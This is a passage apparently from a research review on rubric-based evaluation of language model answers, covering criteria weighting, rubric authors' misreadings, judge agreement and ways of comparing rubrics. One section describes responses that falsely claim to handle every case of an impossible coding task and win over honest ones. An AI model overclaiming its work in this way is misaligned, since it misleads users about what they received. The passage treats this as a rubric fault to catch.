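The verdict on each criterion ranges from −1.25 to 1.25. It starts at 1 if only the first answer meets the criterion and −1 if only the second does. The software then adds 0.25 if the judge prefers the first answer on that point, or subtracts 0.25 if the judge prefers the second. For the cancelled project, suppose the software picks two criteria. "Keeps to what the request supports" has relevance 0.6 and weight 2, and only Response B meets it. "Suits its length to its use" has relevance 0.4 and weight 1.5, and only Response A meets it. If the judge also prefers the answer that meets each criterion, B wins by 0.6 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 0.75.

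On *RubricBench*, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 59.0% with its own criteria to 82.8%, close to the 83.1% it reached with human ones. Most of the gain came from the weights, since accuracy was only 64.3% when the same six criteria were weighted equally. This suggests that models can generate useful criteria but fail to identify which ones matter most. The human lists may not need weights because a reviewer had already removed everything inessential.

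But the system takes its criteria from one bank that serves every request, like the 29 shared criteria that Yang and colleagues selected from, instead of writing new ones for each request. The training pairs also come from HelpSteer3, one of the sources of *RubricBench*'s pairs. Sun and colleagues removed the roughly 5% of examples that shared long word sequences with the benchmarks they tested on, but the bank could still reflect the preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators. The bank did less well on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5% for the human criteria.

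Criteria selected from the bank can miss what a particular request requires. When someone asked a model to polish a self-introduction for graduate school, one answer gave four bullet points of advice and the other returned the revised text. The selected criteria included clear bullet structure, so the judge chose the advice. The human rubric required a revised self-introduction, not an analysis, and led the judge to the right answer. On another request, the human rubric wrongly favoured a long, thorough email over the short reply the requester had described, while the bank's criterion about sticking to the requested content led to the right choice.

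The human criteria and the bank led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. Both were wrong on 3.7% of all pairs. That figure would be about 3% if their errors were independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other only slightly more likely.

### Whether one model can apply another's criteria

In all these methods, the drafter and the judge may be different models, and the judge has to interpret the criteria the same way as the drafter. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with five models from around the time of GPT-4o. Each model wrote usually five to eight criteria, with scales, for a whole task such as summarising news, and then scored texts with them. The results therefore apply only indirectly to rubrics written for each request.

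In most cases, a model gave similar scores with its own criteria whether or not the prompt included sample scores. Agreement between models depended on the subject. When all five models used criteria written by Llama 3.3 to score replies in conversations, their agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On summaries of biomedical articles, agreement was below 0.2 for every criterion written by Llama or GPT-4o, and it was 0 for GPT-4o's criterion on the use of terminology.

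The models also disagreed with people on the biomedical summaries. When the models used the human criteria, their scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.8 for conversations, but at no more than 0.30 for these summaries.

The criteria had names like "Accuracy" and "Coverage", which leave the judge to work out what an accurate, complete summary would say. If the drafter puts the fact in the criterion, such as the acetaminophen dose for a 50 kg user, other models should give more consistent verdicts, provided the fact is right.

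### A model's draft and an expert's corrections

Some benchmark teams already have people work from criteria that models draft. For *Xpertbench*, experts developed criteria from a model's draft, and Maloo chose among drafts from several models. None of the studies in this section tests this directly, but three of their results favour combining human and model criteria. CheckEval, which recovered the most human criteria in *RubricBench*, starts from general criteria that people chose. The human criteria and Sun and colleagues' bank mostly fail on different pairs. The third result comes from Rezaei and colleagues, who measured the effect of a model adding to a human rubric.

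A small Qwen model was trained on scores from different rubrics, then tested on new requests and graded with human-written criteria. On general requests, it scored 58.8% after training on criteria written by o3-mini, 61.0% with human-written criteria, and 63.2% with human-written criteria plus criteria drawn from comparing answers. On expert science and mathematics problems, the scores were 37.1%, 39.2% and 41.5%, in the same order. Adding a fixed list of general requirements to every rubric did worse on general requests (59.4%) than the human criteria alone, so adding more criteria isn't enough by itself. Criteria drawn from a single answer did nearly as well on general requests (62.9%) as those drawn from comparisons, but not on a separate benchmark of everyday instructions.

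In these results, the model reads many answers and finds faults that nobody predicted when writing the rubric. The expert adds requirements that models tend to miss, such as a refusal or the requester's own position, and judges what matters most. The table shows how an expert might correct four criteria that a model could plausibly draft for the cancelled project.

| Drafted criterion | Likely source | Expert's correction |
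|---|---|---|
| Says that the project is cancelled (+3) | the request | raise to +10, because this is the one thing the requester certainly wants to say |
| Has a sympathetic tone (+8) | the request | lower to +1 or delete, because nearly every speech meets it |
| Explains why the project was cancelled (+5) | comparing the two speeches | turn into a fault, because the requester gave no reason |
| Avoids promises about people's jobs (−5) | rubrics for similar requests | reword as "Makes promises about people's jobs", so that the sign fits |

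Three of the four corrections change only the points or the wording. The third correction requires the expert to go back to the request, because the error isn't visible in the draft. A reviewer who reads only the list could easily approve it.

For this reason, experts should write two or three of their own criteria before they open the draft. Otherwise they will tend to correct the criteria in the draft and overlook missing ones. In *RubricBench*, a random pair of human criteria was more useful to Gemini 3 Flash than any number of criteria it wrote itself. However, those pairs came from lists that a senior reviewer had cleaned up, so a hurried expert's first two criteria might be worse.

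## How rubric authors misread the requester

A hurried expert and a language model can both write criteria that are clear and checkable but wrong about what the requester wants. Most of these mistakes have one of five causes, and knowing the cause usually helps fix them.

### Filling a gap with an assumption

One requester in *RubricBench* typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. One response asks for the rate and calculates nothing, while the other assumes 3% and calculates a figure. The first response scores higher on the human rubric, which requires a response to identify the missing rate and compounding frequency, give no figure that depends on a guess, and ask the requester for the missing information. A model's rubric for the same request only checks whether the arithmetic is right for whatever rate the response picked, so the second response wins.

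The request leaves more than the interest rate unclear. A single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3% a year, and to about 913,000 at 7%. If the requester meant to save 120,000 every year, 3% gives about 5.7 million. They may even have been asking how much interest they would avoid by paying off a 30-year mortgage early. All of these answers would meet a criterion that requires only correct arithmetic.

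Rubric authors fill gaps in a request because they tend to answer it in their heads first. Whatever they assume in order to answer it then ends up in the criteria, where it no longer looks like an assumption. A figure, place, audience or tool that the requester never mentioned is a sign of this. For example, an author in London might write criteria about English law for a tenant who asks how much notice to give without saying where they live. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of faults in rubrics, includes such unstated contexts.

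To fix this, the rubric author can check whether each fact in the criteria appears in the request. A fact that doesn't appear should be removed unless a good answer depends on it, as the Swiss holiday plan depended on the budget. The savings request also leaves out a fact that a good answer depends on, and a conditional fault for it could be "gives a single figure without stating the assumed rate".

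That wording works better than the human rubric for a response that shows the result at 3%, 5% and 7% and asks which rate applies. The human criteria would mark that response down for calculating with guessed rates, though most people would find it at least as useful as one that only asks for the rate. The annotators were right about the invented rate, but their rubric is probably a little too strict.

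### Taking an impossible demand literally

Another requester in *RubricBench* wanted generic Java code to convert SQL queries into Mongo queries and "to handle all the cases". SQL is the standard language for querying databases made of tables, while MongoDB stores documents. The annotators thought it unrealistic to handle every case, so they wrote criteria that require the response to say so, define which queries it supports and which it excludes, and implement the supported ones.

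The model's rubric requires a particular software library, a particular code structure, and complete coverage. One response converts only some queries but claims to handle everything. The other explains that full coverage isn't feasible and offers code for a subset. A judge using the rubric accepted the false claim and rejected the honest answer as incomplete.

No response can meet an impossible criterion, but a judge that doesn't run the code may give points to a response that falsely claims to meet it, so in practice the criterion rewards overclaiming.

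Models are prone to this because they build criteria out of the phrases in the request, and people use words like "all" and "never" loosely. The person who wanted the converter probably meant all the queries in their own project, or was tired of examples that break on the second query. The requester with the cancelled project might have added "so that nobody is upset". No speech is certain to achieve that, and an author who reads the remark as a wish for a considerate speech will write better criteria than one who copies it.

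When an absolute word from the request reappears in a criterion, the rubric author can check it by trying to describe a response that would fully meet the criterion. If they can't, the criterion should ask for the closest achievable result, and the rubric should count a false claim of full success as a fault, such as "claims to handle queries that the code can't convert". This wording still works if the author is wrong about what is possible, because a response that really handled every case wouldn't commit the fault. The human rubric lacks this protection because it requires every response to call the task unrealistic.

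A response also shouldn't earn many points just for admitting its limits. In another *RubricBench* example with the same kind of request, the judge had a human rubric and still chose a response whose code compiled but whose conversion logic consisted of comments, so the requester would have had nothing to use. A criterion naming a simple query that the code must convert correctly would have made this failure harder to overlook.

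### Putting professional duty or taste in place of the request

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for three prompts in their own field. Five language models did the same, as did ten lay people who had once used a dietitian or had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Everyone wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then revised them after reading three responses.

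For a prompt about weight loss, one dietitian wrote a criterion ruling out specific diets, such as ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. That is reasonable for a general question, but if a requester has already chosen a ketogenic diet and wants a week of meals, the same criterion would penalise every response that does what they asked.

The researchers noticed that when experts wrote criteria, they answered the prompt as they would for a client or student. A dietitian's client comes back for further appointments, and the dietitian shares responsibility for what happens to them, but many requesters want only one piece of information. One teacher wrote that a response should give the first step and wait for the student to do it before giving the rest. This is good teaching when someone asks for a hint, but a parent checking homework wants the answer.

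Some criteria reflect the rubric writer's taste more than what the response owes the requester. In criteria about quadratic equations, one teacher didn't want the response to describe what the discriminant does (it shows how many solutions an equation has), while another wanted its implications included. Both opinions are reasonable, and a student's request for an explanation is no particular reason to follow one over the other.

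A criterion that appears in nearly every rubric by the same author probably reflects the author's sense of duty rather than what the requester wanted. The author can ask whether the requester would accept the criterion after hearing the reason for it. Someone planning ketogenic meals would probably welcome a warning that the diet is risky with some diabetes drugs, so "warns about the risk with diabetes drugs" is a fair criterion, worth a few points. The same person would not accept a refusal to suggest any meals. A response can usually fulfill a duty by adding something to what the requester wanted.

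Qi and colleagues give the example of a rubric for a haiku about winter that requires five academic citations and a reference list. Few experts would go that far, but the dietitian's criterion would be the same mistake if the requester wanted ketogenic meals. Qi and colleagues also include the opposite error, in which a rubric author takes points off for sensible caveats that the requester never ruled out.

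### Turning one good answer into a requirement

An author who has just read a good answer can easily write a rubric that merely describes that answer. In the study with dietitians and teachers, one response advised a student to multiply both sides of an equation by 4. A model that read it then wrote a criterion requiring a response to identify this as the next logical step. But in an equation such as x/4 + 5 = 8, the student can multiply by 4 to get x + 20 = 32 or subtract 5 to get x/4 = 3, and both lead to x = 12. Under the model's criterion, a good hint that starts with subtraction loses points. One of the teachers, by contrast, had asked for alternative routes.

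Human experts also added criteria based on the responses they saw. After reading a response that opened by saying whether a food was a good choice, one dietitian added a criterion that the verdict should come right away. Another saw bulleted lists and then required a bulleted list of foods. These may be good habits, but the dietitians hadn't thought of them when they had only the prompt.

A rubric has this fault when it requires a particular method, tool, layout or order although the request was only about the result, as the SQL rubric does with its software library. Strictness is fine if the requester asked for it. Someone who specifies the exact field names in a data file probably has another program that will read them, and Qi and colleagues exempt such cases.

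Rubric authors can correct criteria that are too narrow by finding or writing a second good answer that takes a different approach, then loosening any criterion it fails. They can also ask what a required feature was for. For example, "uses this library" might become "converts nested queries correctly", which is presumably why the author wanted the library.

### Missing what the requester took for granted

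People don't mention what seems obvious to them, and a rubric author without their experience may not know that anything is missing. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, using short prompts such as "a photo of a guide cane". Their six objects included a braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing notes by touch) and the Mridangam (a South Indian drum). They had GPT-4o write criteria for culturally appropriate pictures of each object.

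GPT-4o's criteria for the notetaker included a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the drum left out the black circular membrane that gives the instrument its tone. When the researchers generated 50 new pictures of the drum with five image models, every picture from four of the models lacked the membrane, and GPT-4o's rubric had no criterion for that mistake.

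It is hard to tell what a rubric omits by reading it. Usually someone has to see a high-scoring response and immediately reject it. Johnson and colleagues therefore showed pictures to people who knew the objects: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The pictures were photographs and generated images, with spoken descriptions for the blind participants. Participants said whether each picture could represent the object to the public, explained why, and then listed what mattered most. Blind participants considered how someone would hold the cane in the picture and whether fingers could read the braille, which few people would think to mention in a prompt.

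The researchers turned the discussions into five to ten criteria per object. The resulting labels matched the majority of participants on over 80% of the workshop images. The researchers acknowledge that this figure overstates how well the rubrics work, because the rubrics were written from the same judgments. The participants also disagreed with one another on 33% of the images, despite their shared experience.

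Johnson and colleagues left out features that participants disputed, such as red reflective tape on a guide cane. That makes sense for a benchmark of how a community wants to be seen. But a rubric written for one request should cover a disputed feature when the requester's own view of it is known. If the requester's cane has red tape, the rubric should require red tape in the picture.

GPT-4o did better on the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, where its rubric overlapped substantially with the participants' rubric. Outside help matters most when a rubric's author knows little about the subject, but such an author is also a poor judge of how much the rubric is missing.

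### How often authors misread

Qi and colleagues give the most direct figures on how common these faults are, and they also cover faults unrelated to the requester. They took 85 rubrics from five collections, two written by people and three by models, and had three experts annotate each one. The experts first wrote open-ended criticisms, which GPT-5.2 turned into an initial list of fault types. They then labelled rubrics with the list, noted what it missed, and revised it together until they had nothing to add, which took four rounds. Starting with criticisms made them less likely to find only the faults they already had names for. However, the number of types partly reflects the instructions to GPT-5.2, which were to produce seven to ten and to merge types when in doubt.

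| Fault | What it means | Human rubrics | Generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | uses words like "clear" without saying what counts | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | packs several requirements into one item | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | calls for a factual check without the answer or any limits | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | grades the wrong objective or is needlessly strict | 63.2% | 20.0% |
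| Missing criteria | leaves out an expected requirement | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Redundant criteria | counts the same requirement more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | gives similar scores to good and bad responses | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | allows a top score without a better response | 0.0% | 13.3% |

The first four misreadings all fall under "misaligned or rigid", which was over three times as common in human rubrics as in model rubrics. Models wrote vaguer criteria, as the "subjective" row shows, and a vague criterion can hardly conflict with what a requester wants, so the gap doesn't show that models understand requesters better. "Gives appropriate advice" fits both the person with the ketogenic diet and the person without one, because it leaves the judge to decide what is appropriate for each. Human experts commit to a particular reading of the requester, which is useful when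 that reading is right.

The sample is small. The percentages fit 19 human-written rubrics, 12 of them misaligned or rigid, and 30 generated rubrics, 6 of them misaligned or rigid. A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance, but the human-written rubrics came from only two collections, one of complex instructions and one of research tasks. The result may reflect how those two teams worked as much as how people write rubrics in general.

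It also seems to conflict with *RubricBench*, which found that 13.7% of generated criteria were both strict and unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of human ones. This may be partly because a senior reviewer had already removed inessential criteria from the human rubrics in *RubricBench*. Qi and colleagues also label whole rubrics rather than individual criteria, so the length of a rubric matters. If 5% of criteria are too rigid, a rubric with five criteria has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a rubric with 20 has a 64% chance.

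Annotators also agreed less on this fault than on the other seven. Pairs gave the same label 80% of the time, compared with an average of 87%. With three annotators, that means they were unanimous on about 70% of the rubrics and split two to one on the rest. All the agreement figures could have come from a check of as few as ten rubrics, so they are rough.

One of the researchers' examples suggests why people disagree. Their example of a good rubric for code that reads a table from a CSV file gives 5 points for correct parsing, 3 for handling commas inside quotation marks, and 2 for a brief usage example. The requester didn't ask for a usage example, so those 2 points look doubtful under the rule against points for things nobody requested, but most programmers would be glad to have one.

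Qi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.2 could find the faults. They gave it their list and compared its labels with the experts' labels on 50 rubrics. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a checker finds most of the faulty rubrics and raises few false alarms. GPT-5.2 reached 0.75 for "misaligned or rigid" and 0.86 for "subjective".

The 0.75 for "misaligned or rigid" is the more impressive result. At the rates in the table, a checker that flagged every rubric would score only about 0.54 for that fault, but about 0.85 for "subjective", because most rubrics have that fault. The researchers' other signals reached 0.55 to 0.56 for "misaligned or rigid", hardly better than flagging everything. One of those signals was whether several judges agree when they use the rubric, but judges who share a misreading will also agree with one another.

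These faults have some bearing on verdicts. In two of the generated collections, rubrics that led a judge to contradict the human preference averaged 3.66 faults, compared with 3.15 for the others. The correlation is weak, at 0.16, and is for all eight faults combined.

### Whether the requester would do better

Requesters could avoid many of these mistakes by writing the criteria themselves. Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied whether it matters who judges the documents. *Relevance assessment* (Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, 2008) compared three groups of judges: experts who had written the search topic, experts in the same task who hadn't written it, and people who were neither topic authors nor task experts. The groups' judgments agreed poorly, but changing the group caused only small shifts, in a consistent direction, in the search systems' scores and rankings. The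 researchers suggest that outsiders may be able to stand in with some caution, but that topic authors are still preferable.

For rubrics, this suggests that criteria written by outsiders may be good enough to rank models over many requests, as long as the outsiders' mistakes don't favour one model. They are much less reliable for judging whether a single answer served the person who asked, because the mistakes can't cancel out in one case.

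*Mix and Match* (2018), which combines expert and crowd judgments, offers the explanation that the person with the need knows best what they want and that written descriptions of that need are never complete. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) points out that newer collections often leave out the description.

A study of real searches shows more clearly how much a good description helps. In *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) recruited 20 people through volunteer lists at the University of Sheffield and collected searches these people had recently made or were about to make. Each participant described the search, its context and purpose, and what would make a page relevant or irrelevant. One wanted to understand what caused the 2008 recession and said that pages only about the period itself wouldn't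 count. The participants then judged web pages for their own searches and for other people's.

The outsiders generally knew less about the topic, were less interested and took longer, but they agreed closely with the person who had made the search. Agreement was poor in the 2008 comparison, and the detailed descriptions are one plausible reason for the difference. If so, requesters can pass on much of what they know without judging anything themselves, provided somebody asks them. The researchers used a form that would work for rubrics almost unchanged. On it, they advised participants to think about what another person would need to know to do the search for them.

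Professional knowledge doesn't replace this information, and it doesn't always improve judgments. According to Wakeling and colleagues, Chouldechova and Mease found that people who had made real search queries gave more valuable judgments than others, and the researchers attributed this to better background knowledge. Several studies found that knowing the topic helps, but Efthimiadis and Hotchkiss found that assessors without legal expertise judged legal searches better than experts did.

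However, judging documents is easier than writing criteria, and requesters can only write criteria about things they know to look for. Szymanski and colleagues' study shows this with dietitians and laypeople, a pairing similar to doctors and patients. The table gives the average number of criteria on four subjects, before and after participants read the responses.

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Former clients, before | Former clients, after |
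|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Being understandable | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The former clients wrote nothing about whether a diet was safe, presumably because they trusted the advice to be safe or didn't know what could go wrong. They cared more about cost, plain language and how the page looked. For a prompt about Crohn's disease, one of them wanted a basic definition of the illness and its effects, while a dietitian wanted a formula for daily fluid intake. Someone newly diagnosed may need both. With only five people in each group, one talkative participant can shift an average considerably, but the researchers saw the same difference in emphasis when they read the criteria.

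None of these studies compared rubrics written by requesters and experts for the same requests to see which picked the answers the requesters preferred. The former clients weren't requesters either, because the researchers wrote the prompts. On this evidence, requesters should be better at stating the purpose, reader and format, and experts better at identifying dangers and factual errors. It would make sense for the requester to explain the need and remove criteria that don't fit it, and for the expert to write the criteria the requester couldn't have known about.

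### Criteria that change once people see answers

Asking requesters in advance won't reveal everything they want, because they don't know all of it themselves until they see an answer. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) calls this criteria drift. The paper presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and generates checks for them. Users grade a sample of outputs, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree with their grades. Users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them define the criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs the users had seen.

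The table of dietitians' criteria shows the same thing. Before reading any responses, the dietitians wrote nothing about whether responses were understandable, but afterwards they wrote about this more than any other subject. One added the paleo diet and carb cycling to her list of diets to exclude after a response recommended them. The language models' criteria, by contrast, described what was already in the responses and added nothing about missing or faulty content, so grading with them risked approving whatever errors the responses contained.

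If a requester's criteria drift after they read two answers, the rubric can record either what they wanted when they typed the request or what they want now. The later criteria are better for most purposes, because the requester has learned something about their own need. But an answer can also make people want features they would never have missed, as with the bulleted lists.

For the cancelled project, an evaluator could show the requester the two speeches and ask which they would rather give on Friday, and why. Suppose the requester says that the line blaming budget cuts is false and has to go, and that they like the joke at the end of the other speech. They would object to a false reason in any speech, so that objection belongs in the rubric. To find out whether the joke matters, the evaluator can show the requester a third speech that ends without one. If the requester is just as happy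 with it, the rubric's author can leave the joke out.

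## Testing a rubric before trusting its scores

A rubric that correctly captures what the requester wants can still give poor scores. Judges may apply its criteria differently, or long answers may earn points they don't deserve. Grading a few dozen trial responses reveals many of these problems before anyone grades thousands, and the automatic checker that Qi and colleagues tested can flag some wording faults even earlier. Agreement between judges is the first thing to test, because when two judges disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, the score depends on who graded it.

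### Agreement between physicians

HealthBench includes data for this check. Physicians read a conversation and a response and marked whether the response met one of 34 consensus criteria. Two physicians judged most cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. The physicians' agreement was therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

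Borgohain and Mariathas also split the variance of the verdicts (their spread around the average) by source. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, the physician for 2.4%, and the individual case for the remaining 81.8%.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and harmless variation, since some responses meet a criterion and others don't. The disagreement rate can roughly separate the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the chance that two verdicts differ, which makes it about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so physicians disagreeing about the same response account for about 60% of it, and differences between criteria and between responses account for the rest.

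Replacing a few strict or lenient physicians wouldn't reduce disagreement much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of the seven most extreme physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. But physicians had already agreed on these 34 criteria, so wording may matter more in a rubric that one person wrote quickly.

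Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians had separately classified some of the requests by the kind of uncertainty in them, covering 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the request | Cases where physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in the last row as in the first, while true medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. This makes sense because two physicians can agree that a response admits the evidence is unsettled. But if the request omits the patient's age, each physician has to assume one before deciding whether the response was good enough.

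The effect is real but modest, because the classification explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It may also come partly from the criteria, since physicians disagreed most (30%) on the group about seeking context, one of seven, and those criteria tend to be used for underspecified requests. Because 94% of the cases had exactly two physicians and nobody graded the same case twice, the data can't show how often physicians would disagree with their own earlier verdicts.

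When trial judges disagree about a criterion, the rubric's author should reread the request before rewording the criterion. Judges need to agree, but their agreement doesn't show that the criterion is right. For example, judges will disagree about whether a 600-word speech, which takes four to five minutes, meets the criterion "can be spoken in a few minutes." Changing the criterion to "has under 500 words" would end the disagreement, but the requester never set that limit.

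### Errors by model judges

Models apply most rubrics, and a model's judgments can be consistent but wrong. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on 3,486 cases. The criteria, all written or checked by people, came from existing tests of how well models follow instructions.

To find difficult cases, they had four models grade whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The same models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, the case went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1) read the four models' explanations, and the case went into the hard set if both reached the same verdict. Even the easy set therefore contains only criteria on which the four models had first disagreed.

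The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that responses met and on criteria they didn't. Guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |

GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, did little better than guessing on the hard set. Gemini 3 Pro reached 83.0% and o3 84.8%, but o3 had helped decide the correct answers. Two people who checked 160 of the cases agreed with 85% of the labels, so even a flawless judge would probably score well below 100%. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

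How evaluators run the judge also affects its results. On a sample of both sets, GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% when it judged one criterion at a time and explained its reasoning first. It reached 70.4% with the whole checklist at once, and 63.4% without the explanations. Judging criteria separately does require one call for each.

The same choice affects how much a score depends on the judge. On another instruction-following benchmark, three judges graded one small model's responses. When they graded whole checklists at once without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the criteria as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. When they graded one criterion at a time and gave reasons, the three ranged from 62% to 74%. That 12-point gap is smaller, but it still makes scores from different judges hard to compare.

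Judges were weakest on criteria about format, staying in a role, and loosely defined qualities such as whether the response completed the task. Software can check many format criteria more reliably than a model, including many about the order of items, which GPT-4o judged correctly only 61.3% of the time. For the rest, an author can grade about 50 cases by hand, compare the grades with the model's verdicts, and rewrite the criteria the model gets wrong. This won't catch everything, since judges on *RubricBench* sometimes chose the worse answer even with good human criteria.

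### Giving uncertain verdicts less weight

An evaluator can also keep a doubtful criterion and give it less influence. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, propose a way to do this for judges that return only "met" or "not met" with no sign of confidence:

1. The judge decides each criterion six times, each time with the instructions worded differently but meaning the same. The majority gives the verdict.
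2. The software does the same for about 2,000 judgments whose correct answers are known. For each, it records the distance between the share of "met" verdicts and the correct answer (1 for met, 0 for not met).
3. For a new criterion, it measures the distance between the share of "met" verdicts and the majority verdict, and compares this distance with the recorded ones.

The weight of the new verdict is then

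weight = (1 + number of known judgments at least as far off) ÷ (1 + number of known judgments)

Suppose there are 1,999 known judgments. If all six wordings give "met", the distance is 0, every known judgment is at least that far off, and the weight is (1,999 + 1)/(1,999 + 1) = 1. If only four of the six wordings give "met", the distance is 1/3. If 399 known judgments are at least that far off, the weight is (399 + 1)/(1,999 + 1) = 0.20. The response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria.

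This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares a new case with a set of known ones. It guarantees that the judge will give a correct verdict a weight of, say, 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, but only if the new judgments resemble the known ones.

Judges consistently picked the better of two answers more often with the weighting method. On *RubricBench* with human criteria, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points over equal weights, depending on the judge. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, went from 80.3% to 81.8%. On a harder collection of instruction-following pairs, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 13 points. But weighting can't make up for criteria that test the wrong things. With criteria a model had written for *RubricBench*, the same judge rose only from 50.1% to 51.5%, barely above guessing.

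This method misses errors that a judge makes every time, as does the inconsistency rule that Furuhashi and colleagues used to decide when a judge needs a checklist. It also measures the judge's confidence rather than the requester's priorities. Without points, Response B meets three of the four cancelled-project criteria and scores 0.75. Suppose the judge is unsure only about whether Response B addresses the newcomers' position, and that criterion gets a weight of 0.20. The score falls to 2.2/3.2, or 0.69, because the judge doubts the most specific criterion. Such criteria often call for interpretation, so the method may well discount them more than a simple check on length.

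### Comparing a generated rubric with an expert's

An evaluator can compare a model-written rubric with an expert rubric for the same request. Skalnes and colleagues tried the usual methods of comparison on rubrics that Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote for 105 HealthBench questions.

Matching by meaning compares the two lists without looking at any response. Recall is the share of expert criteria with a match in the generated rubric, and precision is the share of generated criteria with a match in the expert rubric. F1 combines them:

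F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If two of four expert criteria match two of five generated ones, recall is 0.50, precision is 0.40 and F1 is 0.44. The similarity ratings in *RubricRAG* are a graded version of the same measure.

The result depends on what the evaluator tells the matching model to count as a match. Suppose an expert wrote "speaks to the two newcomers' position" and a model wrote "addresses the team's worries about their jobs". A generous matcher would pair them because both concern what happens to people after the cancellation, but a strict one wouldn't, because a speech could reassure the team in general without mentioning the newcomers. Skalnes and colleagues tried three definitions of a match: the two criteria measure the same thing, changing one would change the other, and one logically follows from the other. For the same rubrics, F1 was about 0.5 with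 the rating method and about 0.1 with the strictest definition.

The other common method is to compare the scores the two rubrics give the same responses. Dhole and Agichtein correlated these scores across questions, while another version uses eight models' responses to a single question.

The correlation changed with the choice of responding models, although the ranking of the three rubric writers stayed fairly stable. If the set includes one excellent response and one that misses the point, almost any sensible rubric will rank them correctly, so the correlation is high. With eight competent responses, the correlation depends on details that the two rubrics may treat differently. A high correlation also doesn't show that the two rubrics measure the same qualities. Better models tend to write responses that are more complete, clearer and safer, so a rubric about clarity could correlate well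 with one about safety.

The four published measures that Skalnes and colleagues tried all gave scores between 0.3 and 0.75 and showed few significant differences between the three rubric writers. An evaluator would conclude from those figures that the rubrics were all middling, but would not learn what they were useful for.

### Editing the response

To get a more useful answer, Skalnes and colleagues changed the responses and watched what happened to the scores. The method, interventional transfer, has four steps:

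1. A model answers the question, and the judge grades its response with the expert rubric.
2. The same model edits the response to satisfy every criterion in the generated rubric, changing as little as possible.
3. The judge grades the edited response with the expert rubric again.
4. The evaluator divides the number of expert criteria gained by the number that the original response had failed.

Suppose a response meets 6 of 10 expert criteria, and 7 after the model edits it to satisfy the generated rubric. It gained 1 of the 4 criteria it could have gained, so transfer is (7 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 1/4. The evaluator can also have the model edit the original response to fail every generated criterion. If the response then meets 2 expert criteria, it lost 4 of the 6 it could have lost, so transfer is (6 − 2)/6 = 4/6.

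The two directions test different uses of a rubric. A loss on the expert rubric means that a low score on the generated rubric reliably indicates a worse response. A gain means that improving responses by the generated rubric would also improve them by the expert's standard. The evaluator can also swap the rubrics' roles to check whether the generated score changes when a response changes in ways the expert would care about.

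Skalnes and colleagues used responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and pooled the criteria from all 105 questions.

| Edit to the response | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fails the generated rubric | loses 55% to 70% of the expert criteria it had met |
| Fails the expert rubric | loses 40% to 65% of the generated criteria it had met |
| Satisfies the generated rubric | gains 11% of the missed expert criteria with Opus 5's rubrics, and no significant gain with the other two |
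| Satisfies the expert rubric | significant gain only on Qwen's rubrics |

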